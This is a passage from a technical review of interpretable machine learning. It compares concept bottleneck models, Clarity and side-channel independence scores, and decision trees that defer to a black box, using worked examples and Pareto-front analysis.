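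where α and β set the balance. The teacher provides more detail than the label does. For a photograph of a sparrow, it might give 70% to "sparrow" and 25% to "finch", which tells the classifier that the two look alike.

Distillation raised accuracy to 85.5% on ImageNet100, still 5.8 points below the probe. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, it raised accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%, while the probe reached 47.3%. Distillation changes only the classifier, so the improvement comes from better use of the same concept scores. Tapli and colleagues leave open whether the classifier uses the named concepts or leaked information.

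The remaining gap depends heavily on which vision-language model supplies the scores. The figures above use SAIL. With the same image encoder and scores from SigLIP, the concept model reached 90.1%, only 1.2 points below the probe. This could be because SigLIP's scores describe the images better or because they leak more. The experiment with irrelevant concepts used SAIL, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

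CBM-Suite also includes a test meant to detect irrelevant concepts before training. It measures how strongly an image's scores concentrate on a few concepts, on the assumption that good concepts apply strongly to some images and hardly at all to others. The test clearly separates sensible from irrelevant concepts with SAIL, but with CLIP the Roman law vocabulary scored slightly better on CUB than the human-chosen bird attributes.

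### Three controls

The linearity problem suggests three controls for any front that includes concept models of this kind:

- a linear probe on the same encoder, to show how much accuracy the concept layer costs
- the same model with random or irrelevant concepts, to show how much of its accuracy depends on what the concepts mean
- an equal number of concepts per decision for every model

The probe has to use the same encoder as the concept model because accuracy varies more between encoders than between concept models. When Tapli and colleagues replaced their standard encoder with a newer one, the probe's accuracy on ImageNet100 rose from 91.3% to 96.6%, and that of the best concept model rose to 96.1%. Comparing the new concept model with the old probe would suggest that adding concepts improved accuracy by almost five points, when it lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on the same encoder.

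Schmalwasser and colleagues compared the concepts in several concept models, including LF-CBM, with equal numbers of random directions. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the real concepts were only marginally better.

They then used an artificial dataset, Elements, to test the concepts directly. Each image shows one object with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square, and there are 36 classes. Because they knew the true rule linking concepts to classes, they could apply it to each model's predicted concepts in place of the model's learned classifier. If the predicted concepts match their names, the true rule should work as well as the learned one.

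| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, learned classifier | Class accuracy, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, 25% changed at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels on a different kind of image | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned classifiers are almost perfect in every row, so class accuracy can't be used to judge the concepts. The second row shows that even many wrong labels do little harm if the mistakes are random, because they average out during training. Mistakes that follow a pattern don't average out, so if a program reports a boat in every image that contains water, the concept layer learns to detect water and label it "boat".

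Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects described in words, did worst under the true rule, at 4%, although its concept accuracy was 85%. It rarely detected the concepts, but most concepts are absent from any one image, so a model that almost always predicts "absent" will usually be right. The dataset is difficult for such programs because they were trained on natural photographs, not geometric shapes on a white background. The 4% is therefore a poor guide to how Grounding DINO would do on birds, but the table shows that a learned classifier can hide a complete failure to detect the concepts.

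### Equal numbers of concepts per decision

Srivastava and colleagues proposed the Number of Effective Concepts (NEC) to make comparisons fair. It is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight for each class:

NEC = (1/C) × (number of nonzero entries in W_f),

where C is the number of classes. A model of 200 bird species with 1,000 nonzero weights has an NEC of 5. The researchers recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, because a person can easily check five concepts. To reach that number, they increase the penalty on the classifier's weights and then remove the smallest ones that remain. Comparing models at a fixed NEC is the constraint method from earlier sections, with concepts per class as the cap.

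Displaying only the five most important concepts is no substitute for training with a cap. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each species from models trained without a cap, the prediction changed for 49% of the birds with LF-CBM, and for 81% and 98% with two other models. For those birds, the five displayed concepts alone would not have produced the prediction they were supposed to explain.

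The researchers' own model, VLG-CBM, gets its concept labels from Grounding DINO, which has to locate each concept in the photograph. They tested it on CUB with two encoders, CLIP's and a smaller network already trained to recognize the 200 species. The table shows accuracy at an NEC of 5. LaBo also uses CLIP, as does LM4CV, Yan and colleagues' method.

| Model | CLIP encoder | Encoder trained on CUB |
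|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | 25.4% | 68.9% |
| LM4CV | 3.6% | not applicable |
| LF-CBM | 31.4% | 53.5% |
| LaBo | 42.0% | not applicable |
| VLG-CBM | 60.4% | 75.8% |

With CLIP's encoder, capping the number of concepts works as intended, and random concepts do much worse than VLG-CBM. With the other encoder, random concepts reach 68.9% and beat LF-CBM by 15 points. The encoder had already learned to separate the species, so a few random combinations of its outputs are probably enough to tell most of them apart. A comparison with random concepts is therefore still needed even when the number of concepts is capped. VLG-CBM's 75.8% is within a point of the ordinary network's 76.7%, but it is only seven points above the result for random concepts.

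VLG-CBM has another advantage that neither control removes. Srivastava and colleagues asked a language model to list concepts for each species, then used Grounding DINO to search each training photograph only for the concepts listed for that bird's species. If "forked tail" is listed for swallows but not for terns, even a tern with a forked tail gets no positive label for it. The concept labels therefore contain information about the species, as the class-level labels in the original CUB experiments do.

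NEC also measures only one kind of simplicity, the number of concepts used for each species. LM4CV does badly in the table because it links every species to every concept, so an NEC of 5 leaves it with five concepts in total to separate 200 species. In Yan and colleagues' own tests, with a different version of CLIP, it reached 60.3% with 32 concepts in total. VLG-CBM uses about five concepts for each species but may use hundreds overall. Its short lists help someone check a single prediction, but someone who wants to learn a model's whole vocabulary would find 32 concepts easier.

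### Accuracy at each concept budget

In *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) limit the total number of concepts a model uses. Before training, they rank the concepts by repeatedly adding the one that is most informative about the label and overlaps least with those already chosen. They then train one encoder with several classifiers, which use the first 8 concepts, the first 16, and so on. After training, a user can choose how many concepts to use without training a new model. Unlike the models above, these learn from human concept labels, and the main versions adjust the pretrained encoder during training. A version with CLIP's encoder frozen did worse.

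The table shows accuracy on CUB and on LAD, another dataset of photographs with labelled attributes:

| Concepts | CUB | LAD |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.9% | 7.8% |
| 16 | 63.2% | 14.6% |
| 32 | 71.8% | 35.4% |
| 64 | 73.2% | 67.3% |
| All (112 or 256) | 73.2% | 97.9% |

On CUB, going from 8 to 32 concepts adds 31 points of accuracy, and the other 80 concepts add less than 2. On LAD, a model with 64 concepts is still 30 points less accurate than the full model. The number of concepts a person has to read for good accuracy therefore depends strongly on the task.

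Other models do better with the same number of concepts, so neither column is a true front. Chen and colleagues report that a model trained only for 16 concepts reached 65.8% on CUB, compared with 63.2% for the nested model. A nested version with sequential training reached 72.1% with 16 concepts. If that figure is reliable, the CUB curve levels off at half the number of concepts that the table suggests.

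The third dataset, CelebA, consists of photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict whether annotators labelled a face as attractive. Accuracy was between 79.4% and 79.6% at every budget from 8 to 40 concepts. However, "Attractive" ranks first in the published list of the 40 concepts. If the model used that list, its most important concept was the label it was supposed to predict, and the nearly flat front does not show how many concepts the task needs.

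The published ranking for CUB also looks wrong. It puts a spatulate (spoon-shaped) bill in sixth place, with an information value that is possible only if roughly 40% to 60% of the photographs show one, but few birds have such a bill. The names are probably shifted by one place, since "spatulate" comes just before "all-purpose" in CUB's list of attributes. A wrong name would leave every accuracy figure unchanged but would mislead anyone who read the explanation.

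### Clarity

A cap on the number of concepts does nothing to ensure that they are correct. Panousis and Marcos propose a score, Clarity, that combines three quantities:

- Sparsity (S) is the share of concepts that are inactive for a given image.
- Precision (P) is the share of active concepts that human annotators also marked as present.
- Accuracy (A) is the share of images that the model classifies correctly.

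Clarity is their harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3SPA / (PA + SA + SP).

Clarity is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to its smallest component. For a model with a sparsity of 0.95, an accuracy of 0.80 and a precision of 0.10, meaning that nine out of ten concepts it displays are wrong, Clarity is (3 × 0.076) / (0.08 + 0.76 + 0.095) = 0.228 / 0.935, or about 0.24. The arithmetic mean would be about 0.62, which would obscure the low precision.

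The table shows results on CUB with the larger version of CLIP. "Selection" means that an extra layer chooses which concepts to activate for each photograph. Panousis and Marcos tried several ways to train that layer, and the two rows for CLIP scores use different training methods. The post-hoc CBM is another design that adds concepts to a frozen encoder.

| Model | Accuracy | Active concepts (of 312) | Precision | Clarity |
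|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | 55.5% | 52 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| CLIP scores, selection for accuracy | 83.2% | 51 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| LF-CBM | 70.1% | 12 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| CLIP scores, sparser selection | 76.4% | 14 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Concepts learned from human labels | 61.7% | 20 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Concepts learned from human labels, with selection | 77.5% | 11 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The post-hoc CBM, the most accurate model, is wrong on 85% of the concepts it activates. Its precision is hardly better than the 0.11 scored by a model that activated nearly all 312 concepts for every bird. Panousis and Marcos note that the post-hoc and label-free designs were meant for much larger sets of concepts, which may put them at a disadvantage here. Precision also depends on CUB's imperfect annotations of individual photographs, so even a perfect detector would score below 1.

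### Do people trust models with higher Clarity?

Panousis and Marcos tested Clarity on 50 people without special expertise. Each person saw 30 bird photographs, along with the concepts a model had activated and how much each counted for or against its prediction. They rated whether the model had classified the bird correctly, on a scale from −2 (almost sure it was wrong) to 2 (almost sure it was right). A model's trust score is its average rating.

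The study used 100 photographs and 800 photograph-model pairs, which implies eight models. Across them, trust had a correlation of 0.97 with Clarity, 0.94 with precision alone, 0.63 with sparsity and −0.47 with accuracy.

Eight models are too few to show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.86 to 1.00 for Clarity and 0.70 to 0.99 for precision. The models also fall into two groups. Those that learned concepts from human labels averaged 0.79 on trust and 0.56 on Clarity, while those that used CLIP's scores averaged −0.03 and 0.25. Any measure that separates the two groups will correlate strongly with trust. The safest reading is that people notice when a model lists features that the bird they are looking at doesn't have.

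Trust is also different from understanding. The negative correlation between trust and accuracy isn't statistically significant, but people showed no sign of trusting the more accurate models more. A trust score averages over a model's right and wrong predictions, so it can't show whether the concepts helped people tell which were right. The sparrow experiment by Bogani and colleagues came closer to testing this by measuring people's own decisions.

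### One score or a front?

Panousis and Marcos argue that a Pareto front is unsuitable for concept models. They say multi-objective methods let strength on one objective compensate for weakness on another, but they think no amount of accuracy can make up for wrong concepts. A model with excellent accuracy and sparsity can be on the front even if all its concepts are wrong.

The first point is correct. In the table above, the model with 83.2% accuracy is on the front for accuracy, number of active concepts and precision, because no other model is as accurate. But the front also shows its precision of 0.15, so a user who finds that unacceptable can reject it. Of the other five models, only the two that learned their concepts from human labels are on the front, because the one with selection dominates the remaining three. The failures that Panousis and Marcos call invisible on a front are invisible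 only if precision isn't one of the axes.

Their second point applies better to Clarity than to Pareto dominance, under which a strength can't make up for a weakness. Clarity treats its three components symmetrically. At a sparsity of 0.95, a model with a precision of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.8 scores 0.70, and so does a model with a precision of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.5, so 30 points of accuracy fully compensate for 30 points of precision. Compensation becomes impossible only when a component is close to zero.

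Sparsity hardly affects the Clarity score. If the first of those models activated 50 of 312 concepts instead of 16, a reader would have about three times as many concepts to check, but sparsity would fall to 0.84 and Clarity only to 0.68. A designer could raise the score by adding useless concepts that are never active, because sparsity is the share of all listed concepts that are inactive.

A single score is still convenient when someone has to pick one model automatically, for instance to set the threshold above which a concept counts as active. The next table shows what that choice hides. It gives results at six thresholds for the model that learned its concepts from human labels, without selection:

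| Threshold | Accuracy | Active concepts | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 81.1% | 162 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 79.3% | 75 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 72.4% | 36 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 61.7% | 20 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | 46.9% | 10 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 15.4% | 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.26 |

All six rows are on the front, because each step down the table loses accuracy but gains precision and leaves fewer concepts to read. Clarity is highest at a threshold of 0.5, but it is only slightly lower at 0.3, where the model is 11 points more accurate. Many users would choose 0.3 if they saw both rows.

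Clarity can't serve as the interpretability axis of a front, because it is calculated partly from accuracy. Suppose two models display the same concepts for every image, with a sparsity of 0.95 and a precision of 0.5. If one model is right 60% of the time and the other 80%, their Clarity scores are 0.64 and 0.70, even though their explanations are identical. Plotting Clarity against accuracy, as Panousis and Marcos do, therefore partly plots accuracy against itself. The path-based loss for linear models similarly mixes interpretability with prediction error.

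Including accuracy in the Clarity score can remove good models from the front. Of the two models that learned their concepts from human labels, the one with selection has higher accuracy and higher Clarity, so it dominates the other on those two axes. But the concepts of the model without selection are correct more often, 65% of the time compared with 54%. If we take the harmonic mean of sparsity and precision alone, the model without selection scores 0.77 and the one with selection scores 0.69. Both are then on the front, and a user can decide whether more reliable concepts are worth losing 16 points of accuracy.

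## Concept models with a side channel

A concept list that leaves out something the label depends on limits a model's accuracy, even if the model predicts every listed concept correctly. Many designers therefore add a side channel, a path that carries information from the image to the label predictor without passing through the concepts. A side channel can make a concept model as accurate as a black box, but it can also leave the concepts with almost no influence on the prediction. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, proposed a score for how much a model depends on its side channel and used it as the interpretability axis of a Pareto front.

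### Why designers go around the concepts

The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 fall into 20 groups of five. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) uses these groups as concepts. A model given only the correct group has to guess among five classes, so it is right 20% of the time. Any accuracy above that has to come from information that the concepts don't contain.

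Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how much a side channel can add. They cut CUB's concepts from 112 to 22, and those of AwA2, a set of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, from 85 to 9. The table shows accuracy on the final task:

| Model | Side channel | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | no | 84.9% | 76.2% |
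| CBM with yes-or-no concepts | no | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | yes | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Marcou and colleagues' model | yes | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Network without concepts | not applicable | 64.8% | 92.5% |

On AwA2, both models with a side channel come within a point of the black box and beat a classifier given all nine true concepts by more than 15 points. The result on CUB is less impressive than it looks, because the black box is weak. The standard network that Koh and colleagues trained on CUB in 2020 classified 82.5% of the birds correctly.

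Marcou and colleagues' model adds 20 unlabelled numbers to the concepts and learns how the numbers and the concept scores vary together. When a user corrects a concept, the model also adjusts the numbers that usually vary with it. Its training includes Espinosa Zarlenga's intervention loss. Without that loss, and with 500 unlabelled numbers instead of 20, correcting the concepts left the model's accuracy almost unchanged. This version predicted the concepts about as well, so a user would have seen mostly correct concepts that had little effect on the answer.

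The CEM has a less obvious side channel. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives each concept two vectors computed from the image, one for the concept being present and one for it being absent. If the model gives a hooked beak a 10% probability, it passes on 0.1 times the first vector plus 0.9 times the second. A user who sees a hooked beak can make the model pass on only the first vector. But that vector is also computed from the image, so it can still carry information about the species unrelated to the beak.

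Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argued that the CEM overcomes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. On one task with six concepts and 256 classes of celebrity photographs, it was about 5 percentage points more accurate than a network without concepts. They plotted accuracy against an alignment score. To compute the score, they grouped images with similar vectors for a concept and checked whether the images in each group shared the concept's true value. The score rewards vectors for containing the concept but doesn't penalize them for containing anything else. For example, the vectors for "has white wings" were also similar among birds of the same species.

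### Switching the side channel off

Debot and Marra describe all these designs with one probabilistic formula:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z),

where the sum runs over all possible values of c and z. Here x is the image, c the concepts, z whatever the side channel passes on, and y the label. The three factors are the concept predictor, the side channel and the final stage.

In default mode, the model uses p(z | x), the side channel's distribution given the image. In bottleneck mode, it replaces this with p(z), which is the same for every image, so the image can affect the label only through the concepts. Designers can compute p(z) by averaging the side channel's output over the training images, or the model can learn it.

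The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of predictions that stay the same when the side channel is off:

SIS = (1/N) × (number of cases where the two modes give the same label),

where N is the number of test cases. (A sentence below the paper's definition describes the score as the share that change, but the formula counts the ones that don't.)

Suppose a model judges whether a face is young from one concept, grey hair, and one side-channel number z, which averages zero. It answers "young" when 1 − 2 × (grey hair) + 1.5z is positive:

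| Grey hair | z | Result in default mode | Result with z = 0 | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | no |
| 1 | −1 | −2.5 | −1 | yes |

Three of the five answers stay the same, so the SIS is 60%.

Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality to find the margin of error of a score measured on a sample. With N cases, the chance of being off by at least ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). They state that a score of 60% on 1,000 cases has a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. But setting the bound to 5% gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 0.043, so the interval is 55.7% to 64.3%. A margin of 2 points would take about 4,600 cases. The usual normal approximation gives narrower intervals, but its margin for 1,000 cases is still 3 points.

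The SIS also limits how much accuracy the side channel can add. A prediction that stays the same when the side channel is turned off is either right in both modes or wrong in both, so the two modes' accuracies can't differ by more than 1 − SIS. If turning off the side channel made Marcou and colleagues' AwA2 model about as accurate as the CBM in the table, at least 23.6% of its predictions would change. Its SIS would then be at most about 76%, even though the model responds well to corrections.

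### Readable inputs and a readable final step

Debot and Marra distinguish two kinds of interpretability. A model is functionally interpretable if a person can read the function that turns the concepts and the side channel's output into a label. Weighted sums, logic rules and small decision trees usually qualify. A prediction is representation interpretable if it uses only interpretable information, which for Debot and Marra means only the concepts.

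A model can have a simple final stage or meaningful inputs without having both. If a side channel passes on a single number that already encodes the label, and a linear final stage copies it, the function is very simple, but a reader learns nothing about why the model chose that label. A neural network that uses only the concepts has meaningful inputs, but nobody can follow how it combines them.

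Sometimes making the final stage readable increases the need for a side channel. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present, a function called XOR:

| c₁ | c₂ | z₁: c₁ without c₂ | z₂: c₂ without c₁ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear stage that receives only the concepts computes w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b and outputs 1 if the result is positive. The results for the two middle rows must therefore be positive, and those for the first and last rows must be zero or less. But each pair of results adds up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, so no choice of w₁, w₂ and b works. If the side channel supplies z₁ and z₂, the linear stage only has to check whether their sum is above 0.5.

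The concepts already determine everything this side channel adds, but the channel does part of the calculation where the reader can't see it. Without it, a linear stage can match at most three of the four rows, so if the rows are equally common, a perfectly accurate model of this kind has an SIS of at most 75%.

Other ways to judge side channels miss this problem. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) introduced a completeness score, which estimates how much of the information needed to predict the label is in the concepts. The XOR model would score very well. Zabounidis and colleagues tried to make the side channel statistically independent of the concepts, but that would rule out z₁ and z₂ and ruin the model's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, an independent side channel could still supply everything that the group doesn't reveal. Debot and Marra therefore argue that independence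 from the concepts is neither necessary nor sufficient for representation interpretability.

### The fronts for faces and digits

Debot and Marra tested five designs:

| Model | What the side channel supplies | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Residual Model (CRM) | a vector | neural network |
| CEM | two vectors per concept | neural network |
| Linear Residual Model (LRM) | a vector | linear |
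| Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) | a logic rule for this case | applies the rule |
| Concept Memory Reasoner (CMR) | a choice from a learned list of rules | applies the chosen rule |

The last three are functionally interpretable. But a reader of DCR can't tell why the side channel supplied a particular rule. If a case has five concepts, all present, the rule might require all five, only the first, or none, and the prediction would be the same.

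One dataset was CelebA, which has about 200,000 images of faces. The models predicted the labels "male", "young" and "attractive", which the researchers removed from the concepts. The other dataset was MNIST-Addition, where the models predicted the sum of two handwritten digits. The concepts identify the two digits, so they fully determine the sum.

To make models rely less on the side channel, the researchers added a training penalty for differences between the default and bottleneck predictions. This is the weighted-sum method with dependence on the side channel in place of model size. They tried 13 penalty weights from 0 to 5 and three network sizes, then plotted only the configurations on each model's Pareto front. The plots in the main text show one random seed, and the appendix shows two more separately. The plots therefore show the best results of a search, and a user who trains one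 model with a chosen penalty weight may get a worse result.

Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS on both datasets. CRM and CEM used their side channels even on MNIST-Addition, where the concepts alone are sufficient. With the penalty, both could reach high accuracy there without depending on the side channel. On CelebA, where the concepts are insufficient, the penalty let users choose how much accuracy to give up for a higher SIS. The penalty also made models respond more to corrections. An earlier method for increasing a model's use of its concepts, randomly switching off the side channel during training, raised the SIS less before accuracy fell.

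On CelebA, the most accurate LRM trained with the penalty was right 84.75% of the time, and the most accurate one trained without it 84.94%, a difference small enough that another random seed could easily reverse it. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed side-channel numbers, whereas with it the large weights belonged to concepts such as grey hair. However, the size of a weight is an imperfect guide to its influence, because the concepts are 0 or 1 while a side-channel number can be much larger. This pair of models shows that a model can rely less on the side channel with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show that the loss would stay as small if the side channel were removed.

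On MNIST-Addition, LRM and DCR could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. This is the XOR problem again, and it arises because Debot and Marra give each possible sum its own yes-or-no output. With only the digits 0 and 1, "the sum is 1" is true when exactly one of the digits is 1. If LRM instead picked the sum with the highest score, a linear model could solve the whole task without a side channel. It could give each sum s the score 2s(a + b) − s², where a and b are the digits. For each s, this is a weighted sum of the concepts plus a constant, and it is highest when s equals a + b.

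CMR also failed at first, although its list of rules should have been able to express addition. When the researchers gave it rules taken from decision trees, it was nearly perfect on both accuracy and interpretability. But those rules are close to an addition table, since a sum such as 9 can come from ten different pairs of digits.

The fronts are harder to interpret because the experiments didn't switch off the side channel in the same way for every model. Models trained with the penalty learned p(z) during training. Models with vector side channels that were trained without the penalty received the average of their training vectors, an input that might not have occurred in training. Some of the difference in SIS may therefore come from a better way of switching off the channel. A fairer test would freeze the unpenalized models and fit p(z) for them too. The five designs also don't include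 a plain CBM or a black box, so the fronts don't show how much accuracy a side channel adds or how much remains to be gained.

### What the score misses

A plain CBM has no side channel to switch off, so its SIS is 100% by definition, even if its concept scores leak. In an experiment from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, a model had to tell odd digits from even ones using only its scores for "is a 4" and "is a 5", although none of the images showed a 4 or a 5. The true concepts were useless for this task, but the model was right 69% of the time. It would still get an SIS of 100%, as would the linear model whose concepts had names like "yeoxs".

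Debot and Marra reduce this risk by rounding concept predictions to yes or no and by not letting errors in predicting the label change the concept predictor. They take these precautions in their experiments, but the score doesn't include them. The precautions also don't eliminate the risk, because *Promises and Pitfalls* also found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry a surprising amount of information about an image. A front for these models therefore needs a separate measure of leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) propose measuring it with information theory in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*.

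A perfect score can also mean lower accuracy. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model whose internal state is the sum of contributions from "known" concepts, "unknown" concepts and a remainder. Removing the remainder raised the share attributed to concepts to 100% by construction, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gives 25%. The researchers kept the remainder. The "unknown" concepts would probably also count as a side channel under Debot and Marra's definition, because no one has tied them to a human meaning.

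The SIS measures how often removing the side channel changes the answer, not how much the side channel contributes to it. In the first row of the grey-hair example, the side channel supplies 1.5 of the 2.5 points, but the answer stays the same without it. The score can also be high when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose a hospital's model ignores its concepts and flags 10% of patients. With the side channel off, it gives every patient the same answer. If that answer is "don't flag", it matches the original answer for 90% of patients, so the SIS is 90%.

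A test from Zabounidis and colleagues would show that this model ignores its concepts. They replace one case's predicted concepts with those of another case chosen at random. The hospital's model would make exactly the same predictions as before, while a model that used its concepts would become less accurate. They also run the reverse test, a precursor to bottleneck mode, in which they feed in random side-channel values. Reporting the accuracy of both modes alongside the SIS would help too.

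A model with a low SIS may still be worth using. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is useful, since experts often explain their decisions only partially. For his hybrid CBM, switching off the 500 unlabelled numbers would show how partial the explanation is. A user could also compare the model's answers for each bird with those numbers on and off, and rely on the concepts as an explanation only when the answers agree, much as some decision trees handle the cases they can and pass the rest to a black box.

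## Decision trees that defer to a black box

In the trees that Schwartz and colleagues study, some leaves hold a prediction and others defer the case to a black box. A person can always follow the tree to see why it deferred a case, but can follow the prediction itself only when the tree makes it. Interpretability here means coverage, the share of cases that the tree answers.

*Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) introduced this measure as "transparency", which is 1 for a readable model on its own and 0 for a black box. Rudin has described the trade-off as a myth. In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023), Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji respond that hybrid models turn it into something researchers can measure and optimize. That is true of the trade-off between accuracy and coverage, but the measure assumes that people understand the cases the readable part answers.

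Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024) introduced the name "partially interpretable" in *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, which uses lists of rules instead of trees. They want explanations to be sufficient, meaning that everyone who meets the stated conditions gets the same prediction. Explanations fitted to a black box afterwards are often not sufficient. For example, a bank might tell one applicant that a salary of $15,000 was too low and then lend to another who earns $10,000. The path to a predicting leaf is always sufficient, because every case that follows it gets that leaf's prediction.

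### Choosing which leaves to defer

Schwartz and colleagues minimize two quantities. Risk is the error rate of the whole system, including the black box's mistakes on the cases it receives. Uncoverage is the share of cases that the tree defers. The weighted-sum method combines them as

risk + λ × uncoverage,

where λ is the penalty for deferring. Once the tree's splits are fixed, each leaf can be settled separately. It should defer if the black box's errors on its cases, plus λ for each case, come to less than the tree's own errors.

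Suppose a hospital's tree sorts 1,000 patients into three leaves:

| Leaf | Patients | Tree's errors | Black box's errors | Cost of deferring, λ = 0.2 | Cost of deferring, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 25 | 20 | 120 | 45 |
| 2 | 300 | 60 | 30 | 90 | 45 |
| 3 | 200 | 80 | 30 | 70 | 40 |

With λ = 0.2, the hospital treats five deferrals as equal to one error. Only leaf 3 should defer, since its total loss is 70 if it defers and 80 if it doesn't. The risk is then 11.5% and the uncoverage 20%. With λ = 0.05, leaf 2 should defer as well, which lowers the risk to 8.5% and raises the uncoverage to 50%. The tree alone has a risk of 16.5%, and the black box alone has 8%. These four options form the front for this tree. Switching from deferring on leaves 2 and 3 to using the black box alone is hardly worthwhile, because the hospital would lose the explanations for the other half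 of its patients to lower the risk by half a percentage point.

Whether to defer a leaf depends on how many more errors the tree makes there than the black box. If the outcomes in leaf 3 were so unpredictable that the black box also made 80 errors, deferring would not improve accuracy, even though the tree is wrong about 40% of those patients.

The hospital could instead cap the share of patients deferred to the black box at, say, 30%. Choosing which leaves to defer is then a knapsack problem, where a leaf's weight is its share of the patients and its value is the errors that deferring it would avoid. Most trees have few enough leaves for a program to solve this exactly.

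### Three ways to build the tree

The harder problem is choosing the splits. Schwartz and colleagues compare three algorithms.

**PI-Branches** searches for the tree that minimizes the weighted sum plus a fixed penalty for each leaf. It extends Branches, an existing exact algorithm, by letting each leaf either predict or defer, whichever adds less to the total. Even a perfect set of further splits would add the penalty for at least one more leaf, so the search can skip those splits wherever stopping at a leaf already gives a lower total. This rules out many trees. The method needs yes-or-no features and a lot of memory.

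**CART-and-convert** grows an ordinary CART tree without using the black box, then selects which leaves should defer to it, as in the hospital example. Schwartz and colleagues meant it as a simple baseline.

**PI-CART** grows the tree one split at a time, as CART does, but considers deferral at every split. CART can choose splits by entropy, which is zero when all the cases in a leaf have the same label and highest when the labels are evenly divided. PI-CART uses a version of entropy in which a leaf may divide its bet between the two labels and deferring, and pays λ times the share it places on deferring. The result differs from ordinary entropy only where the black box is informative enough. The test is whether

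J = (share of positive cases it flags) − (share of negative cases it flags)

exceeds λ. A black box that flags 90% of the sick patients in a leaf and 10% of the healthy ones has a J of 0.8, while one that guesses has a J of about 0. PI-CART therefore favours splits that separate the regions where the black box is informative from those where it isn't, at the same computational cost as CART.

### How much could a better tree gain?

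Schwartz and colleagues prove a limit on what CART-and-convert can lose by ignoring the black box. They compare it with an ideal method that knows the best splits and the best leaves to defer. For any cap on uncoverage, the difference in risk between the two methods' trade-off curves is at most

R(1 − 2R\*) + δ + α ≤ ⅛(1 + 2ε)² + δ + α.

(The curves join the points that the weighted-sum method can reach with straight lines.) The terms are:

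- R is the error of the grown tree if it never defers, and R\* is the error of the best possible tree that never defers.
- ε is R − R\*, the amount by which CART falls short of that best tree.
- δ is the loss from choosing the wrong leaves to defer after the tree has been grown.
- α measures how unevenly the black box's errors are spread over the regions that a tree could separate.

To calculate α for one set of regions, we add up the black box's excess errors in the regions where its error rate is above its overall average. In the hospital example, the black box is wrong 8% of the time overall, so if its errors were spread evenly, it would make 24 in leaf 2 and 16 in leaf 3. It actually makes 30 in each, an excess of 6 + 14 = 20 errors, or 2% of the patients. The theorem uses the largest such value over all allowed trees.

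The proof shows why the simple method benefits from a black box whose error rate is the same everywhere. Deferring a case then always has the same expected cost, z, which is that error rate plus λ. CART-and-convert can defer everything or nothing, so its total cost is at most the smaller of z and R. The ideal method can do better by deferring only where its tree is weak. But a leaf that predicts its majority label is wrong at most half the time, so deferring its cases leaves at least 2z times its original cost. The ideal cost is therefore at least 2zR\* when z is below one half. The gap between these two bounds is widest when z equals R, where it is R(1 − 2R\*).

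Intuitively, if the penalty for deferring is the same for every case, the tree should defer the cases it predicts worst. A tree grown to predict labels already tends to separate easy cases from hard ones.

If ε, δ and α are all zero, the gap is at most 12.5 percentage points, a limit reached only when R\* is 25%. For an R\* of 5%, the limit is 4.5 points. The limit is loose. If the hospital's best tree had an error of 15%, the first term alone would allow a gap of 11.6 points, more than the 8.5 points between its tree and its black box. The α term matters less when the black box is accurate, because the excess errors can't exceed its total errors. A black box that is wrong 3% of the time has an α of at most 3 points.

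### Results on tabular data

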